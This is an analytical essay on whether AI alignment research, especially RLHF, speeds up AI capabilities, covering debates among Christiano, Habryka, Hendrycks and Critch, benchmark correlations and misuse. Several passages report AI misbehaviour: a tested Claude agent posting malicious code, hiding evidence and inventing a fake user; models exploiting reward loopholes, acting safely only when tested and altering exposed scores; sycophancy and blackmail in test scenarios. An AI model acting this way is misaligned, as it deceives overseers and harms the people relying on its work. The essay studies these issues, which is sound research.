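Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Christiano had greatly underestimated the harm. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

To check the $10 billion figure for ChatGPT, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion. He guessed that investment could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

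Christiano at first called the estimate totally unreasonable. So many other events could claim an effect of that size, he argued, that together they would explain far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. Independent effects partly cancel, so if 100 events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total change is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

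billion dollars, not a trillion. When he learned how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, he was willing to accept the $10 billion.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring it one to two weeks sooner. Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI and might therefore have three to five times the effect, or three to ten weeks. His own estimate was higher because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

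| Who estimated it | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Implied by Habryka's estimates | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect (at least half) | At least 4–8 weeks |

Nobody has measured how investment changes the date of AGI, so all of these are guesses. They are also guesses about different things. Christiano wanted to subtract whatever other people would have built anyway, and he thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have made something equally good without the earlier RLHF research. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. He said RLHF teams at companies with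 no connection to Christiano's would be better evidence. He knew of none focused on capabilities except Anthropic's, which former OpenAI staff had set up. DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback by September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

Another reader argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, if others would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up AI, if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that the benefits of this have to be weighed against the harms. That is a fair answer, but it means he can't dismiss the harms by arguing that RLHF was inevitable while still counting all the benefits of having it early.

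### Whether supervised training would have been enough

Habryka said the main point of disagreement was Christiano's view that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without RLHF. If that is right, RLHF added little to the race. Habryka thought such a product would have been much harder to build without RLHF, because RLHF gives developers more control, especially over the offensive or embarrassing statements that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

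Christiano's evidence, the modest difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, has two weaknesses. The models may have started from different pretraining data. More importantly, OpenAI trained the supervised model, text-davinci-002, partly on model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had already learned from human judgments, though without a reward model or reinforcement learning. A small difference between the two models is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI could have achieved without human ratings.

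Habryka cited as evidence Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the best available substitute for RLHF had failed to produce a commercially viable product, and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

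This evidence is weaker than Christiano's because it depends on a guess about Sydney's training. One participant in the discussion thought that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Sydney also read search results, and some users planted text on the web to influence it. It ran on a version of GPT-4, so its underlying model also differed from ChatGPT's.

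But Sydney does show that Christiano's comparison leaves out a chatbot's worst answers. Preference tests, such as those OpenAI ran on InstructGPT, measure typical answers to typical requests. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot also cares how badly it might answer people who are trying to provoke it. Two models could be almost equally helpful on average, yet only one might be safe to release to millions of people. Neither Christiano nor Habryka had a comparison of models' worst answers, so the evidence they cited doesn't settle the question.

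### Christiano's misjudgment and his warnings in 2026

Christiano found a different criticism more convincing, that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to smaller models. He had expected debate, and methods that split hard tasks into easier parts, to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later said he had been wrong by a factor of about 100. His mistake weakens the best argument for developing RLHF early, because the harder research it was supposed to make possible couldn't begin until models were much larger.

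He also thought that safety-minded people had accelerated AI much more by training large language models than by developing RLHF. He believed that AI researchers put too much faith in clever ideas and too little in building bigger models, and that OpenAI, by training GPT-3, corrected this mistake sooner than others would have.

By 2026 Christiano was much more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was now a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". In a Toronto lecture that November, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like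 a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

Christiano's concern is partly about RLHF, the kind of training he helped to invent. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid, because training rewards a system for getting a high score and not for helping people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. It posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and hid the evidence from the project's maintainer. It then created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. In 2023, Christiano had called it a "completely open empirical question" whether AI systems would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures.

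Christiano now wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said in an interview quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Without that protection, a rival could steal a laboratory's methods and race ahead if the laboratory later slowed down for safety reasons. He estimated that fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

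This is in some tension with his overhang argument, since chips and money would keep accumulating during a pause on algorithms. But it is only a partial reversal. Even in 2023 he sympathized with the view that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models just to study them sooner. He also valued time near the arrival of dangerous AI more than time long before it, and he thinks its arrival may now be close. His hope that RLHF would lead to better methods has been only partly fulfilled. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

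### Avoiding capability externalities

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had asked safety researchers to report how their methods affected capabilities. In an exchange with Christiano in early 2023, Hendrycks went further and said researchers should explicitly aim to avoid measurable gains in general capabilities. He blamed OpenAI's alignment team for hastening ChatGPT through its work on InstructGPT, which he said led Google to compete harder and billions of dollars to flow into AGI projects.

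Christiano wanted to weigh costs against benefits instead. If $S$ is a project's contribution to safety, $C$ is how much it speeds up AI, and $X$ is the harm from each unit of speed, the project's value is

$$V = S - X \cdot C$$

He compared a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability with one that produces 1 unit of safety and no capability. If one unit of capability offsets $X$ units of safety, the first project is worth $10 - X$ and the second is worth 1, so the first is better when $X$ is less than 9. A strict rule against capability externalities would choose the second whatever the value of $X$.

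Hendrycks agreed that the ratio of safety to capability is what ultimately matters, but thought researchers would calculate it badly. They don't know the true values, their employers want better models, and people tend to find reasons for what they already want to do, which is harder under a simple rule.

Hendrycks and Christiano also disagreed about which safety research would avoid speeding up AI. Hendrycks listed work on resisting adversarial inputs, detecting unusual inputs and hidden triggers, transparency, and honesty. Christiano replied that unreliable and dishonest answers are major obstacles to selling AI, so solving these problems would make it more valuable too. Hendrycks distinguished commercial value from general capability, and thought safer products would speed up AI much less than direct work on capabilities would. He said that if adversarial training ever became the best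 way to improve an image classifier's ordinary accuracy, capability researchers would rush to work on it and safety researchers should move to something else.

His predictions have held up fairly well. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and interpretability has contributed to capability mainly by supplying a diagnostic test for new architectures. The rule would have excluded RLHF and most other methods that laboratories later adopted. But it favors methods that laboratories have little commercial reason to use, and the InstructGPT researchers had feared that developers would ignore such methods.

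Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, doubts that any list of safe topics is possible. In a 2024 essay he argued that advances in alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", because companies quickly adopt better ways of making AI do what they want, which help them ship products and improve the tools their own developers use. A model that follows instructions can help write the code for a dangerous model. Interpretability helps developers understand and improve what they are building, and a truthful model will answer questions from someone building an unsafe system.

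Like Christiano, Critch thinks faster progress can sometimes be safer, for example if it prevents AGI from arriving when there is a huge surplus of computing power for it to exploit. He was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public begin to understand and deal with AI. He didn't conclude that researchers should stop, but he advises them to think about who will receive an idea and what the recipients will do with it. This advice is more realistic than sorting topics into safe and dangerous, but it gives researchers much less guidance than Hendrycks's rule.

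Even experiments designed to reproduce dangerous behavior can reveal ways to make AI more capable. Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's defense imagined researchers trying to make an agent seize control of its own reward. At first a simple safeguard stops it. To make the test more realistic, the researchers also reward the agent for exploring, and it learns enough about its surroundings to get past the safeguard. They now have a useful warning, but they have also shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable. Christiano thought such studies mostly required giving a weak system the right motive and opportunity, not finding new ways to make it more capable.

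### Secrecy at MIRI and frontier research at Anthropic

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep new research private by default and publish a result only after explicitly deciding to. It feared that some of its ideas could help others build more capable systems. It also wanted its researchers to think without worrying about whether each idea would be safe to share.

By the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research begun under this policy had gone more slowly than hoped and that it was looking for new approaches. The policy kept other alignment researchers from checking or building on MIRI's unpublished work. It may also have kept useful ideas from capability researchers, but outsiders can't tell without seeing that work.

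In March 2023, Anthropic published its case for building frontier models, the most capable of their time. It argued that safety researchers need access to such models because some safety methods work only on large models, and some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Anthropic acknowledged that building frontier models could speed up AI. It said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, and that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held back its release and used it for safety research.

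Christiano praised Anthropic for showing this restraint even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He thought critics should object when laboratories generate hype to benefit themselves, not when safety research makes products more useful. But he did not find Anthropic's and OpenAI's arguments for advancing capabilities to study safety problems sooner persuasive. He said much of that research would be just as easy to do later, when more capable models existed anyway.

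Christiano's mistake about debate supports both sides. If debate needs models 100 times larger than he expected, researchers need large models to study it, as Anthropic argued, but they could have waited for other companies to build them.

### Seeking a negative alignment tax

The 2024 essay arguing for a negative alignment tax proposed treating capability gains as an advantage. It reported a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, most of whom did not think that alignment and capability were mutually exclusive. The respondents had overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capability research.

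The essay argued that developers would build more capable AI whatever safety researchers preferred, so the best safety method would be one that improved performance so much that nobody could compete without it. Companies would then adopt it out of self-interest. The essay cited RLHF as an early, imperfect example and expressed hope that better ones would come from "prosocial" designs, which would build concern for other agents into an AI system's own goals. It also cited OpenAI's o1 as evidence for rewarding each step of reasoning, but one reader pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way.

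Critics objected that a method can improve today's products without narrowing the cost gap between safe and dangerous AI. Suppose the easiest dangerous system would cost $100 billion to build and the easiest safe one $150 billion. A method that cuts both costs by $20 billion has a negative alignment tax in the ordinary sense, since it makes AI cheaper and better. But the safe system would still cost $50 billion more, and the dangerous one would arrive sooner.

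Another critic repeated the charge that RLHF hides problems, and used spam as an example to argue that it makes the overall situation worse. Developers can use RLHF to train models that detect automated accounts or models that make those accounts seem more human, and the critic argued that the second is easier. The essay's defenders replied that the alternative to safer models was the same models without safeguards, which would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax.

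The proposal is most convincing for methods whose safety benefit and performance gain depend on the same mechanism. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, for example, the opponent that stopped the model from fooling its judge also improved the model's mathematics, so a company that wanted the improvement would have had to keep the opponent. With process supervision, developers could keep the performance gain and drop the safety benefit, as when Math-Shepherd replaced people's judgment of each step with a test of whether the step led to a correct answer.

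### Misuse and censorship

Another objection applies even if alignment research doesn't speed up AI. A model that reliably does what its controllers want is more useful to controllers with bad aims. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this about Constitutional AI in 2022, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, extend the argument to AGI. An AGI with the wrong goals might take power from people, while one that reliably does what a small group wants could give that group more power than anyone can safely hold. Alignment adds to the second risk because a dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing its own goals.

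Some alignment researchers argue that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. RLHF and Constitutional AI make models more helpful and honest, which also makes their answers more useful to someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users can often get around it with carefully written prompts, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove it cheaply. Developers can go further and replace the model's goals with their own. An AGI might refuse to cooperate with misuse, but customers may not want an assistant that resists instructions. Many safety researchers also want systems that accept correction, which would let anyone who took control of such a system redirect it.

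Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off might be avoidable. An AI system could have goals limited in time and scope, or goals that take account of everyone's interests, not just its owner's. They also recommend better defenses against attack, methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and above all good governance. Their argument is mainly about future systems. Current models have given would-be attackers some help, but two early studies of biological attack planning found no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

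Evidence of misuse for censorship is more direct. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, because the same training can make a model refuse to explain bomb-making or to discuss a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies must also prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models' answers are "safe".

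| Where developers intervene | Resources needed | Depth of the change | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Very high | Fundamental | Chinese companies remove text containing forbidden keywords |
| Post-training | Moderate to high | Persistent | Chinese companies train models to refuse political questions |
| Hidden instructions and output filters | Negligible to moderate | Superficial | Elon Musk's chatbot Grok promotes Musk's political views |

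Some of these examples have little to do with alignment research. Censors used keyword filters long before there were language models, and changing Grok's hidden instructions required no special training. The refusal prompts are better evidence, because they use a standard safety procedure for political ends. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government that couldn't train models to refuse could ban them instead. But alignment methods have fewer drawbacks for the censor than a ban, because citizens can still use a capable chatbot and may not notice what it leaves out.

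Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards could help criminals and harm vulnerable users, and the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision. They propose independent audits, tests for political bias and suppressed information, and competition among many models. They also discuss a libertarian view in which a perfectly aligned model would be a loss of freedom, and ways of getting around a model's safeguards are a kind of insurance, like software for evading internet censorship.

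### Which policies changed what researchers published

MIRI's policy had the clearest effect, because it kept most of the institute's new research private. Anthropic's policy changed the timing of a product and kept some capability research unpublished. But the company published its main alignment methods, including RLHF for helpful and harmless assistants and Constitutional AI, so others could learn how to use them to build better chatbots.

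OpenAI's alignment researchers also published the methods that became most useful commercially. The company became more secretive in 2023, when it withheld details of GPT-4's size, data and training. It cited both competition and safety, so it is hard to attribute the change to worries about speeding up AI.

Hendrycks and Mazeika provided a worksheet for reporting research's side effects on capability. Hendrycks's group attached it to some of its papers, but it did not become standard in the field. Broader requirements to discuss a project's social effects have also had limited influence. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of statements written under one such requirement at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, which found that most authors discussed these effects superficially and stressed the benefits. The 2026 guidelines for another leading conference still let many authors use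 a standard sentence instead of a substantial discussion.

Christiano's proposed pause on algorithms would go much further than any of these policies because it would stop research, not just its publication. He admitted in November 2026 that few people shared his view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

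## Technical entanglement or laboratory incentives

Hendrycks and Critch disagreed about whether alignment researchers can avoid speeding up AI. The answer depends partly on why laboratories adopted methods such as RLHF. If better supervision makes a model better at whatever developers train it to do, capability gains are hard to avoid. But if laboratories select safety methods because they are profitable, researchers could work on unprofitable methods instead.

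### What each explanation predicts

The entanglement explanation starts from the fact that a training algorithm pushes a model towards whatever the reward measures. A reward that reflects developers' wishes more accurately should therefore improve any behavior they train with it, from refusing to help a poisoner to fixing a bug. Even developers with no interest in safety should then adopt methods that make the reward more accurate. In its strong form, the explanation also predicts that removing the part of a method that makes it safer will hurt performance, because the same part makes the reward accurate.

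The incentives explanation is that companies favor alignment techniques that also benefit them financially. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a post from the AI research-assistant company Elicit, defines an "alignment windfall" as an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to improve its finances within three to twelve months. RLHF is one of its examples. The post argues that competing companies take the windfalls they know about and treat alignment taxes as inefficiencies to eliminate. If this is right, we should expect companies to drop any part of a safety method that costs more than it earns, and to neglect methods that work equally well but bring in no money.

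Technical entanglement and laboratory incentives are compatible explanations. An alignment technique can improve performance only if something technical links safety to performance, and a company adopts the technique because the improvement is profitable. The fact that companies adopted RLHF therefore fits both explanations. They predict different results when a developer tries to separate the safety part of a technique from the rest.

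A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* gave an example where a technique's safety use is easy to separate from its capability use. A developer can have an AI agent think through an action's consequences before taking it, which might include whether the action will work, what it will cost or whether it is ethical. The agent uses the same machinery for each question, but adding the ethical check takes slightly longer. The technique can therefore make agents more capable while its use for safety still carries a small alignment tax.

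### Competence and aims

Under the broadest definition of alignment, doing what users intend, no experiments are needed to show that alignment and capability are entangled. Even buying chips counts as alignment work, since GPT-4's answers fit users' wishes better than GPT-3's largely because OpenAI used more computation to train it. But a definition this broad can't explain why laboratories adopted RLHF and ignored impact penalties.

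The usual reply is that a system can be competent and still pursue the wrong aim. Some people feel no compassion but are very good at making and carrying out plans. An AI like that could run companies and do research. It would be profitable as long as its owners could control it, so it could be sold without anyone first solving the problem of its aims.

The reply suggests that the overlap between alignment and capability may be temporary. When an assistant fails mostly because it misunderstands requests or can't complete them, the same training improves both alignment and capability. Once it can complete nearly every request, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from pursuing the wrong aim, and fixing those may not make it more capable.

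### Which safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weighted sum of test results on which the models differed most. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

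$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. They treat anything below 40% as low.

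| Area | Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognizing moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Ethics | Avoiding harmful choices in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Ethics | Not repeating the user's opinions (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Scalable oversight | Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 78% |
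| Scalable oversight | Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 89% |
| Bias | Three tests of stereotyping and discrimination | −37% to 33% |
| Robustness | Older tests with altered or misleading text | 46% to 82% |
| Robustness | Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around refusals) | −43% to −28% |
| Misuse | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −88% to −81% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked model capability. Scores on others were nearly independent of it, and more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

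The choice of measure can decide whether an area looks entangled. Calibration is a good example. On a general knowledge test, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds two terms together. For a model that gives every answer with confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$, it is

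$$(p - c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores $0 + 0.24 = 0.24$. One that is right 95% of the time with 85% confidence is less well calibrated but scores $0.01 + 0.0475$, or about 0.06. The second model scores much better because the second term rewards accuracy.

Truthfulness can likewise be separated into accuracy and honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first pressures a model to lie, then asks it several times, without pressure, what it believes. It measures accuracy by whether those beliefs are true, and honesty by whether the model contradicted them under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had an 87.3% correlation with accuracy and a −59.9% correlation with honesty. This result supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier recommendation of honesty as a research topic that would not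 advance general capability.

These correlations compare models, though, while the argument about absorbed techniques is about methods. A high correlation means that a laboratory can raise its safety score by building a more capable model, not that an alignment method makes a model more capable. In oversight experiments, for example, researchers use GPQA to measure how much some form of help improves a judge's verdicts on difficult questions. A model's own GPQA score measures how much science it knows, so it was bound to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback that improves mathematics scores.

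### Results for newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in results from 53 models on 56 tests. For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior, a model's ranking on a safety test correlated more strongly with its ranking on capability tests than with its ranking on other tests of the same property. Refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones were exceptions, and models that did well at one tended to do badly at the other. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

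BBQ is a bias test that asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Some of the correlations may also come from how the tests are designed, since Desai and colleagues found that tests marked by a language model resembled one another more than tests of the same property did.

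*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline score had a 76% correlation with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless had a correlation of only 16%. Models with more knowledge behaved less safely in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (a correlation of −44%), but did better at ordinary retail service tasks (60%).

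Safety properties don't form a single group. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren and colleagues and found that many of the safety tests whose scores don't correlate with capability don't correlate with one another either, apart from the three jailbreak tests. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether alignment as a whole is entangled with capability, since recognizing a moral problem is entangled with it but resisting flattery of the user is not.

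### How much computation the methods were worth

Several of the methods in this history improve different things, which makes their effects hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them to a common unit. Suppose a model trained with computation $C$ performs as well with some added method as an ordinary model trained with computation $C'$. The method's compute-equivalent gain is then

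$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means the method helps as much as training with five times the computation. The researchers estimated the gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own, so many of their figures are lower bounds.

| Method | Main original purpose | Where the gain appeared | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (supervised training and RLHF) | Alignment | Following instructions | More than 3,900 |
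| InstructGPT | Alignment | TruthfulQA and two summarization tests | More than 130 |
| InstructGPT | Alignment | Many other language tests | None |
| WebGPT, trained by imitation | Truthfulness | Answering questions at length | More than 13 |
| Process supervision, compared with outcome supervision | Alignment and capability | Mathematics | About 8 |
| Trained verifier with 100 samples | Capability | School mathematics | More than 26 |
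| Chain-of-thought prompting | Capability | Several reasoning tests | About 9 |
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Capability | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20 |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Capability | Difficult mathematics | More than 67 |

The figure of 3,900 is the product of two gains. Supervised training improved on even a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and RLHF then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic because it is based on people's preferences, which are exactly what RLHF trains a model to satisfy. The gains were large on what the reward measured and absent on many tests of other things. This supports the entanglement explanation for behavior that developers train, but gives no reason to expect RLHF to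 make a model more capable in general.

The figure for process supervision depends on a bigger assumption. In a small-scale comparison, process supervision raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times as much pretraining had scored 20 points higher under outcome supervision. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of computation, 8 points are worth

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

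times the computation. Two data points are a weak basis for that line.

Gains can be misleadingly large when extra pretraining would have helped little. If ten times the computation raises a score by only one point, a method that adds three points counts as a 1,000-fold gain. Researchers also tend to report the tests on which their method does well. Davidson and colleagues therefore trust the overall pattern more than any single estimate.

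Safety research produced some valuable capability methods, but so did work with no safety motive. Except on the tests closest to its own training target, RLHF's gains aren't notably larger than those from better data, tools or prompts. Training with the safety-derived methods also usually took less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, and about 0.3% for InstructGPT. A company would have adopted any method with that ratio of benefit to computation, whether or not it came from safety research.

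The estimates leave out human labor, which matters most for process supervision. Its training used very little computation, but OpenAI's 800,000 step labels would have taken more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. Math-Shepherd automated this labeling within months.

### Capability training that taught models to exploit loopholes

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) tested whether training a model to do better at its tasks also makes it better behaved, as it would if alignment and capability were the same thing. It used four environments in which a model could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. Nobody told the models to look for one.

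The flaws resemble problems in real training. They allowed a model to behave safely only when the situation looked like a test, claim too often that its answers were correct, copy text to do better on an automatic measure, or change a score that the environment had left exposed. Models often learned to exploit these flaws. Sometimes their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only ordinary performance would have had no warning.

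The habits carried over to other tasks in limited ways. Other models could also learn them through supervised training on the outputs of a model that had learned them. In several cases, habits learned by reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned by imitation.

The study shows that entanglement is mainly one-way. Better supervision can raise performance, but higher performance doesn't ensure that the supervision was good. The study also shows where incentives fail. A company has a reason to fix a reward that produces bad code, because customers complain, but much less reason to look for a loophole that doesn't lower its performance figures.

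GPT-4o's flattery of its users was a similar problem in a commercial product. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry opinion post, blames the flattery on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from OpenAI's website. Such ratings are a cheap form of human preference data, and people like to be flattered. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the flattery much worse, but only after the public noticed.

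### The cases compared

The table compares the methods. The adopters in the fourth column are either companies that were not founded around AI safety or researchers who aimed to improve performance. Some adopters, including DeepSeek, also train their models to avoid harm.

| Method | Stated motive | Earlier version without a safety motive | Adopters without a safety agenda | Safety part kept or lost |
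|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Safety, and tasks with goals that are hard to specify | Yes, on small problems | Meta, DeepSeek | Kept human judgment in place of hand-written goals; still can't supervise work that people can't judge |
| AI feedback | Harmlessness and supervision by AI, with faster development | Only loosely, in teachers' marking rubrics | DeepSeek, Moonshot | Kept readable principles; mostly lost the focus on harm |
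| Trained verifiers | Performance; truthfulness in WebGPT | Yes, for stories and mathematics | Huawei, among many | Mostly lost the aim of helping people check claims |
| Process supervision | Safety and capability | Yes, a step-level verifier for reasoning | DeepSeek, which later dropped it | Lost human approval of each step |
| Critique models | Helping people find flaws | Unclear | DeepSeek, perhaps independently | Partly kept, as filters that save experts' time |
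| Debate | Supervising answers that people can't judge | Partly, in Minsky's *The Society of Mind* | Researchers seeking more accurate answers | Lost the opposed incentives and the weak judge |
| Quantilizers and impact penalties | Safety | Unclear | None known | Remained in research papers |

Developers focused on performance used some version of every method except those in the last row, as the entanglement explanation predicts. However, companies also imitate successful products, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. After ChatGPT, a competitor had good reason to copy RLHF even without knowing which part of OpenAI's approach had worked.

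The last column favors the incentives explanation. Math-Shepherd omitted human judgment of each step, and multiagent debate omitted the opponents and the judge. In both cases developers could discard the safety part and keep most of the performance, which shouldn't be possible if the strong form of entanglement is true.

In other experiments, however, the safety part and the useful part were the same component. Removing the critic from Google DeepMind's debate training let the model fool its judge and made the model slightly worse at mathematics. OSVerify, the system that filters out flawed proofs, helped both experts and an AI mathematician through the same ability to find errors.

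Laboratories seem to keep the parts of a safety method that prevent failures that also make the product worse. A developer who wants correct answers to mathematics problems has to stop a model from fooling its judge, because a model that does so gives wrong answers. But if the model reaches correct answers by steps nobody has approved, the product is just as good. Entanglement therefore explains why a safety method can raise performance at all, while incentives explain which parts of the method laboratories keep once they can separate them.

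### What the laboratories chose to study

A list of famous methods doesn't show what laboratories do with safety research in general. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including AI feedback and debate | 39% |
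| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| Safety by design | 3% |
| Unlearning | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0% |

The largest topic is the one with the clearest commercial use, as the incentives explanation predicts. Within that topic, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor improvements to RLHF over more speculative ideas such as debate, because the benefits would come sooner and more reliably. They also thought that preventing power-seeking, which only three papers dealt with, could make systems less valuable, since a system that manages a supply chain has to plan and pursue its goals persistently.

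Interpretability fits the incentive explanation less well. It made up almost a quarter of the papers, though its commercial benefits are indirect and uncertain. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than profit does. Laboratories will evidently study a safety topic with no obvious commercial return, but studying a topic takes far fewer resources than changing how they train their main models.

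The count leaves out companies' unpublished research and puts each paper in only one category. It also covers a period before laboratories relied heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

### Selection bias

People remember the safety methods that were absorbed into capability work because those methods became important. Suppose researchers proposed 50 safety methods, of which 6 improved performance and became famous, 20 made performance worse, and 24 were never properly tested. Someone who looked only at the famous ones would find that all of them improved capability, although only 12% of all the proposals, or 23% of those properly tested, had been shown to do so. These numbers are invented, since there is no agreed list of safety proposals from which to calculate the real ones.

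Capability research labeled as safety research adds a second bias. Ren and colleagues describe three reasons it gets that label: well-known safety researchers or teams carry it out, companies want good publicity, or applicants want money from funders who care about safety. If a project was capability research all along, its later use for capability isn't a case of absorption. Work on trained verifiers may be an example, since OpenAI's best-known paper on them gave no safety motive.

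Secrecy could bias the record in the opposite direction. Delaney and colleagues note that a company might not publish safety research that also improves its models, because competitors could use it. Outsiders might therefore never have heard of the most successful cases of absorption.

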